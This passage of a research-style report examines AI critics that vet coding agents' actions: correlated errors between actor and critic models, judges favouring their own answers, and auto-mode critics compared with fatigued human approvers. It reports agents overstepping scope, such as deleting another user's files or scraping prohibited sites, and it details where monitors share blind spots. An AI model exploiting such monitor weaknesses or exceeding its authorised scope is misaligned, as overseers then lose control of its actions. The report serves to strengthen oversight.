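Nobody seems to have measured s directly for coding agents and the rules on their actions, but researchers have measured how far models' errors overlap on other tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

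Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models of similar size. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and size. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers to grade the others. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it underrated more accurate models because it marked their answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. A critic that checks actions could likewise miss errors it shares with the actor and raise false alarms when only the critic is mistaken.

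Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that level:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Across 130 models, the more accurate a model was, the more its mistakes resembled those of other developers' models.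 The researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and they note that their results do not prove that similarity causes the higher marks.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models solve problems and check solutions across nine test sets. Checking improved results most when the checker came from a different model family, and least when a model checked its own solutions. The more the checker's usual solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a stricter test on medical questions about images, in which the researchers hid which model had written each wrong answer. Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors. This could be because a model misses an error for the same reason it made it, or because it prefers a familiar style.

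When a critic answers only yes or no, two wrong verdicts on the same action are always identical, so the important measure is how often the models are wrong together. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is a little like deciding whether a planned action contradicts a website's terms. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once.

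Kohli converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, 0.391, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The nine judges' majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one item in eleven. A verdict counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, so some errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. However, differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

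The floor also varies between tasks. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a 2026 study of 67 models, every model tested failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have got those right. Each of the 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models tested. Correlations between pairs of models are not enough to determine this floor, because the same correlations can occur with different numbers of questions that every model fails.

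Faulty answer keys could exaggerate the overlap, since two accurate models would both appear to err on a mislabelled question, but mislabelling probably doesn't explain all of it. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found an average correlation of 0.28 between models' errors on simple statements with almost no labelling mistakes. These studies make it unlikely that s is zero for a critic of actions, but their percentages are not estimates of s, because a verdict on a command, unlike the answer to an exam question, may depend on who owns a file or what the user meant.

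### A stronger critic in customer service

In *No Action Without a NOD*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested critics on agents that served simulated retail and airline customers under a written policy, using a successor to tau-bench. NOD stands for navigator, operator and director. The navigator keeps a structured record of the task, including what the customer wants, which limits apply and what information is missing. The operator talks to the customer and proposes actions. The director is the critic. It reviews only actions that change records, such as cancelling a booking, and can approve them, send them back for revision or block them.

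The record helps when an important fact comes up early in a conversation. In one example, a customer asks to return an item and mentions that they lost it. Several questions later, the agent asks whether to proceed with the return and the customer says yes. An agent that has lost track of the first message may process a return it should refuse.

Yang and colleagues ran the navigator and operator on six smaller open models and used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the director. They also tested a simpler arrangement in which the same small model reflected on its own work. With this arrangement, the share of completed tasks rose for all six models on the airline tasks but fell for five of the six on the retail tasks.

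The full system cut policy violations by more than half. In retail, violations were the main cause of failure in 20.6% of tasks without the system and 9.2% with it, averaged over four Qwen models. The airline figures were 31.7% and 10.5%. But the rate rose from 2.3% to 4.4% for the model that started with the fewest retail violations.

GPT-5.1 also labeled which failures were policy violations. If it misapplied a rule, it might approve a violation as director and then attribute the failure to another cause, so the violation would go uncounted. Yang and colleagues checked 100 of its labels by hand and agreed with 91, so such errors are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

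For the variants of the system, they reported the share of tasks the agent completed and the share of its record changes that were correct, but they did not report violations. The table gives averages calculated from the results for each of the four Qwen models.

| Arrangement | Retail tasks completed | Retail changes correct | Airline tasks completed | Airline changes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
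| No check | 41.2% | 77.4% | 35.2% | 82.0% |
| Same model reflects on its work | 38.9% | 78.4% | 39.3% | 84.2% |
| Task record, no critic | 50.0% | 78.1% | 39.3% | 82.5% |
| Task record, same model as critic | 48.8% | 78.8% | 39.8% | 88.2% |
| Task record, GPT-5.1 as critic | 53.4% | 87.4% | 43.7% | 91.5% |

Much of the improvement in completed tasks came from the task record alone. On retail tasks, a critic running on the same model as the actor made almost no difference to the accuracy of record changes, while a GPT-5.1 critic raised it by about nine percentage points. On airline tasks, the same-model critic achieved more than half of GPT-5.1's gain, so a critic can help even when it shares all the actor's training.

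GPT-5.1 was stronger than the Qwen models and came from another company. Yang and colleagues also ran all three roles on GPT-5.1, so that the actor and critic were the same model. Compared with GPT-5.1 working alone, the share of correct changes rose from 86.6% to 91.5% in retail and from 88.7% to 92.0% in airline. This suggests that a strong model can benefit from a critic prone to the same mistakes, although the task record may account for some of the gain.

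These variants do not fully separate the critic's strength from its independence, because Yang and colleagues did not test a critic about as strong as the actor but from another model family. They did show that access to a stronger model was not enough on its own. When GPT-5.1 only rewrote the task record, without telling the agent that its plan was wrong, the agent completed 39.2% of airline tasks. It completed 46.5% when GPT-5.1 could object and ask for a revision, but not block the action outright. In retail the difference was only about two points.

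### Reviewing code from the same model

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic and an actor that run on the same strong model. In OpenAI's Codex, this model writes code and reviews proposed changes, but OpenAI trained it for reviewing as a separate task. The reviewer can search the whole project and run code, which helped it catch more of the serious problems and raise fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

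The researchers gave the reviewer different amounts of computation and measured how many known problems it found. It found many of them even with little computation. At every level, it found a larger share of the problems in code written by people than in code written by Codex, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as they reduced the computation.

Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but Codex's errors might instead be subtler. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that stronger models' errors are harder to detect in general. OpenAI's test also can't show how large the blind spots are, because it includes only known problems that an earlier model found and a person confirmed. It excludes any problem that both generations of reviewer missed.

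The difference was smaller in everyday use. Authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, and after 53% of its comments on changes by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. These percentages measure how useful the comments were, not how many problems the reviewer missed. The main lesson for checks before execution is that a critic with little time to think may do worst on code from its own model.

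### Failures an agent could have fixed

A model can miss an error that it has the knowledge to recognise. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026), agents wrote programs that carried out tasks without calling a model at each step. In some versions, the agents also had to write checks on whatever their programs relied on. The researchers then froze the programs and changed something in their surroundings, such as the effect of an action in a game or the meaning of a reply from another program. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance.

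The checks often missed failures. For Codex running on GPT-6.1 Sol, they missed 52% and 55% of failures in two arcade games, 64% in managing a simulated online service, and 89% in compiling a daily report from several apps. They caught all eight failures in a fifth task, a survival game. When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 missed failures in one arcade game, all 37 in the online service, and all 55 in the reporting task.

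The checks had mostly tested the wrong things. Adding checks on 32 randomly chosen relations in the programs' records removed most of the misses in the case the researchers examined. Explaining the purpose of the checks also helped Codex. After it was told that only a failed check would call it back, its new checks missed 6% of failures in the arcade game, down from 69%, and none in the reporting task, down from 95%. Checks written by three open models still missed 84% to 100% of failures after the same explanation.

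These checks were code rather than a critic's verdicts, and they looked for failed tasks rather than broken rules. The experiment is still relevant because the same agent decided how to do the task and what to check. A nightly price script could have the same weakness. If its checks confirm only that each page loads and contains a price, they will miss a ban on scraping that a shop adds to its terms, even though the agent could probably recognise the ban if asked about it. A developer should therefore tell the critic what its check is meant to prevent, and should not let the actor choose everything the critic examines.

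### Another model family, a stronger model or more facts

In the invented example, a critic that caught every breach outside the shared blind spots would still miss breaches in 1.5% of actions. Halving s to 15% while keeping m at 10% would do better, missing them in about 1.2%. But a critic from another model family may be weaker. If it halved s but raised m to 30%, it would miss breaches in about 2.0% of actions, more than the original 1.85%.

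Gorbett and colleagues studied this trade-off with 15 open models. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, then 0.5% of false claims would get past both models if their errors were independent, and 5% would if the first model also made every error the second made.

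Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models' verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both methods used simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, so the figures may differ for written verdicts. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer should test the particular pair rather than rely on the companies' names.

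Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from using another model family. Their checkers judged solutions that another model had produced, while the models in Gorbett and colleagues' study judged fixed claims. A critic that judges commands is closer to Lu and colleagues' checkers. Gorbett and colleagues also note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's work, which would leave more room for a different family to help.

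Song compared pairs of reviews on errors planted in work by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A small model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude. Because the errors were planted, the test did not measure how well either model finds the mistakes Claude makes on its own.

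Zhou and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a checker than a much smaller model, including when the answers came from a strong model. If the actor is already the strongest model available, the developer has no stronger critic to use. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a nearly equal critic may make many of the same mistakes as the actor.

Giving the critic outside facts can remove some of the blind spots it shares with the actor, without a change of model. A critic that judges a small shop's terms from memory has the same gaps as the actor, but it doesn't need to remember the terms if the harness supplies the current text. Before a deletion, the harness could similarly list the files and backups that the command would remove. Lu and colleagues' results support this approach, since checking helped more with logic and mathematics, where a model can work through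 the answer, than with factual questions, where the checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver.

*VeriHarness* (2026) gives a related reason why a model can catch its own errors. A check can direct the model to look up a source or repeat a calculation for one claim, even if the model had the same tools during the task and didn't use them that way. Errors can still be missed if nobody examines the claim or if the evidence can't settle it. For example, looking up a shop's terms won't help a critic that misreads them.

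For the price script, the harness should therefore supply the terms first, so that any critic knows what they say. If the actor's model may misread some clauses, a sensible next step is to use a strong model from another family as the critic. The harness can ask the user when the two models disagree, but this will miss many errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

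### Measuring the overlap

The most useful measurement would compare several actors and several critics on the same breaches. Each actor would write its own scripts, since planted errors may not be the kind it overlooks. People would label the breaches, because a model could share the errors under study. Every critic would judge every script without knowing which model wrote it, as in *Verification Mirage*. If a critic missed more breaches in scripts by its own model than equally difficult ones in scripts by other models, that would be evidence of shared errors, or at least of a preference for familiar work.

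The researchers could then test each remedy separately. They could measure the effect of independence by using an equally strong critic from another model family, and the effect of strength by using a stronger critic from the actor's own family. They could also run every critic with and without the terms and the list of affected files to see how many misses came from missing facts. Cases that a critic misses even with the full text would suggest misreading or faulty reasoning.

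Each critic should judge each breach several times. Han shows that two verdicts per breach are enough to estimate how correlated the critic's misses are. Estimating the floor takes many more verdicts, because a critic that approves a breach twice might still reject it the third time.

Once a critic is in use, a developer can find some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask models to judge a statement and its opposite, exactly one of which must be true. For a shop, the pair could be "These terms prohibit automated price collection" and "These terms do not prohibit automated price collection". If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. The method detects only contradictions, so it misses cases where both models consistently give the same wrong answer. In three of the four datasets, it found 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted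 in their written verdicts, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes.

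## How good a critic has to be

Having a person approve each risky action is one way to address blind spots that the actor and critic share, because a human reviewer does not share the actor's training. People did this job before critics did, so they are the obvious baseline for judging a critic. But a critic can do better than a distracted person and still miss too much to guard a live database.

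### The case for human approval

The user knows what a request meant, including the unstated parts. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on routine operations such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, meaning only their own files but not saying so. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the critic approved.

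The three products' critics approved between 54% and 93% of such out-of-scope actions. For 132 of the 143 actions, the rule that put them out of scope appeared neither in the request nor in the results of earlier actions, so no critic could have read it. The person who typed the request might still have stopped the deletion after a quick look.

A person can also answer for a decision. If an engineer approves a deletion that destroys the company's records, the company can ask why and stop letting that engineer approve deletions. It can't hold a critic responsible in the same way, so whoever chose to rely on the critic is responsible instead.

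Anthropic conceded in March 2026 that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, because it replaces that person's judgement with a critic that sometimes errs. It intended auto mode for people who would otherwise switch the checks off, and for tasks where careful approval isn't worth the effort. The case for human approval therefore depends on how carefully people review each action.

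### What people approve

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's March figures and 97% in its August figures. Most prompts are harmless, so these rates don't prove carelessness. If one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

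To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, which ran the sessions in a test environment rather than on the testers' own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

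The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode's critic blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Critic blocked | Critic allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The second column suggests that people will catch little of what a critic misses. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the critic allowed. Combining both reviews would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People also did worse as they saw more prompts. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the critic's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the likely cause, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also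 have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The study is large enough to show that these testers missed most of the dangerous commands. It is weaker evidence about developers at work, who have their own files to lose and may look harder. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study does not show how well either reviewer handles doubtful cases. Auto mode's known misses mostly involve doubt about what the user agreed to. Anthropic did not report how many harmless prompts the testers and the critic rejected in these sessions, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also sells the product that did better, so an independent replication would be valuable.

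Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode using real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

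### When people do better

People did much better in an experiment with clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of the overreach and about 6% of the actions the task required. It probably helped that there were only 18 prompts and that they described each action in ordinary words. The familiar consequences also helped. Only 21% of these participants let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but 88% let it make an unrequested call to the airport.

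In a second group, a model approved the actions it considered safe and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven overreaching actions, and participants approved 46% of them. If a critic asks the user about doubtful cases, a bad action can therefore still run after the critic has correctly identified it. A third group, which wrote standing rules in advance, did worst. Its members chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

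Developers usually see less informative prompts than Yan's participants did. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and traced 105 of them partly to user review. In 31 of the reports, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. A prompt for `python3 setup.py`, like one for `python collect_prices.py`, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

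In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code were nearly as likely to do this as the others (61% versus 67%), and the difference could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do it than those who did not (70% versus 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much developers used agents.

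These are developers' own accounts of their habits, and a quick approval is sensible when an action is familiar and harmless. Still, the survey weakens the argument from responsibility, because an approval can establish who is to blame without showing that anyone understood the action. About half of the developers sometimes accepted code they didn't fully understand to save the time of rewriting it, and 46% feared having to answer for code that they hadn't fully understood or no longer saw as their own.

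### Plans and limits

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of requests to approve single actions. A plan appears once, before the work begins, and explains what the agent intends to do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) similarly identifies plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things agents show for approval, and single-line commands as the least.

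The 39% does not show that people catch dangerous plans, because a user can also reject a plan for being too complicated or not what they wanted. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. People may also defer to an agent on larger choices. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code on a statistical analysis, and 86% of the time they chose the option that the researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favour.

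People can help more reliably by stating limits at the start. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to each request, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files, the critics missed 8–26% of the 132 actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer permitted actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. For the price script, telling the agent in one sentence to leave out shops whose terms forbid collection may help more than approving dozens of commands.

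### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose a critic misses 17% of dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode in March. If it reviews 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous, it catches on average 10 × 0.83 = 8.3 of the dangerous ones and lets 1.7 through. It also blocks 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40 harmless actions, so only about 8 of its 48 or so alarms, or one in six, are real.

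The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common violations are. If d is the share of actions that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, that share is

d(1 − m) ÷ [d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f]

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
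| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

Users already approve most prompts, and a user who sees mostly false alarms may start overriding them. This is a good reason to return a block to the agent first, so it can try a safer way, instead of asking the user each time.

Human review looks worse on the same numbers. A person who caught 13.6% of dangerous actions would let through 8 or 9 of the 10. A careful person might miss fewer than the critic, but at ten seconds per action would need about 28 hours to review all 10,000. Agents also produce far more than people can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that reading everything their agents write would take even the company's non-technical staff half their working week.

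Small miss rates add up. If a session contains 200 reviewed actions and one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the critic will miss an average of 200 × 0.001 × 0.17 = 0.034 dangerous actions per session. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in n sessions is

1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.17)²⁰⁰ⁿ

The chance that the critic misses at least one dangerous action is about 3% for one session, 49% for 20 and 97% for 100. A company with 500 such sessions a day should expect 17 misses a day. If only one action in 100,000 is dangerous, the company should expect about one miss every six days. Real misses are likely to come in clusters, because a critic that approves a bad action once will probably approve it again when another agent proposes it.

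### How harm sets the acceptable miss rate

The expected harm from a critic's misses is the number of actions it reviews, multiplied by the share that are dangerous, the miss rate and the average harm per miss. If a company's critic reviews a million actions a year, ten of which would destroy a database beyond recovery, a 17% miss rate means losing 1.7 databases a year on average. To expect no more than one loss in ten years, the company would need a miss rate of 1% or less. If it could restore any database within an hour, 17% might be tolerable. Reliable backups may be easier to get than a critic with a 1% miss rate.

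Harm also determines how sure a critic should be before it blocks an action. If H is the harm of a miss and F is the cost of a false alarm, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds

F ÷ (F + H)

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) assumes that letting through an action that should never run is 50 times as bad as interrupting needlessly. At that ratio, a critic should block anything with more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. For an action that only needed approval, Turan uses a ratio of five, which raises the threshold to about 17%.

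With these weights, the policy that scored best on 125 deliberately difficult actions sent almost everything to a person. That works only if the person stays alert. Turan simulated a reviewer who is fully reliable for 25 reviews and then gradually tires. When this reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked 64% of all actions. The result follows from the assumed fatigue and is little evidence of how quickly real people tire, but it shows how asking for more approvals can make a system less safe.

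The harm of a miss depends on who suffers it, whether anyone can undo it and whether anyone notices.

| Missed action | Who is harmed | Can anyone undo it? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a live database | The company and its customers | Often, if backups survive | The company, as soon as it needs the data |
| Leaking an access key | The company and anyone whose data the key unlocks | The company can cancel the key but can't recall copied data | Perhaps nobody until someone misuses it |
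| Breaking a website's terms | The website's owner | The user can delete the data, but may already have used or shared it | Perhaps the owner, but rarely the user |

One breach of a shop's terms usually does much less harm than a lost database, so a higher miss rate might be acceptable. However, the shop has no part in the review and did not agree to the risk. The user benefits from a miss, because the spreadsheet contains more prices, while a false alarm leaves a gap that the user can see and complain about. A developer who adjusts a critic in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it more lenient toward scraping, and the drop in complaints will look like an improvement.

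The usual ways of collecting test cases have the same weakness. Somebody had to notice the 52 real overreaching actions that Anthropic collected, so they probably don't include breaches that only an outsider would mind. The examples on Anthropic's severity scale all harm the user's own side: a leak of a company's source code, deleted rows in a live database and an overwritten scratch file. Letting the user decide would not reliably protect the shops either, since people given ScrapeBench's neutral request declined only about half of the sites that prohibited scraping.

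Breaches of terms are also not rare in a task like the price script. If 34 of the 40 shops prohibit collection and a critic judges each shop separately with the same error rates, it will block about 28 of those 34 and let the script scrape about six. It will almost never block a shop that permits collection. Misses matter far more than false alarms in a scraping task, whereas false alarms are the main nuisance when a critic reviews ordinary commands.

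### Testing a critic for a particular use

A developer can work back from the harm to be avoided to the miss rate it requires, as in the database example, and then test the critic on enough dangerous actions to establish that rate. If the critic catches all n dangerous actions in a test, the developer can be 95% confident only that its true miss rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 dangerous actions with no misses, so 52 cases are too few.

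The test cases also have to resemble the intended use. Auto mode's critic missed 17% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of real overreaching actions, but 13 of 24 (54%) in tests by Yang and colleagues, where the requests left out the rules. Both samples are small, and the critic ran on different models, but a company whose users write vague requests should give the second figure more weight. It should test the critic on its own agents' actions and its users' real requests.

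Someone then has to check what the critic approved. A random sample is inefficient when violations are rare. In the example with 10,000 actions, a sample of 1,000 approved actions would have only about a one-in-six chance of including a violation the critic missed. Checking all deletions of shared data, all transfers to outside addresses and all visits to websites that prohibit scraping is better. For the price script, an auditor who does not need the spreadsheet could compare the addresses the script fetched with each shop's terms. This requires a record of what the agent did, and only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

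The critic then needs a fair comparison with human approval. A trial could randomly assign developers, working on their own projects, to approve actions themselves, rely on a critic or do both. Some of those who approve actions themselves would see a plain-language account of each action's effects instead of the bare command. The researchers would count harmful actions, needless blocks and the time people spent, and outside reviewers would look for harm to third parties. If attentive people with good approval prompts still missed more harmful actions than the critic, there would be little reason to keep them approving single actions. If they missed fewer, the company could ask them to review only the few actions where a mistake would be hardest to undo. If neither reached the required rate, the company would have to block the action in code or make it reversible before letting an agent attempt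 it.
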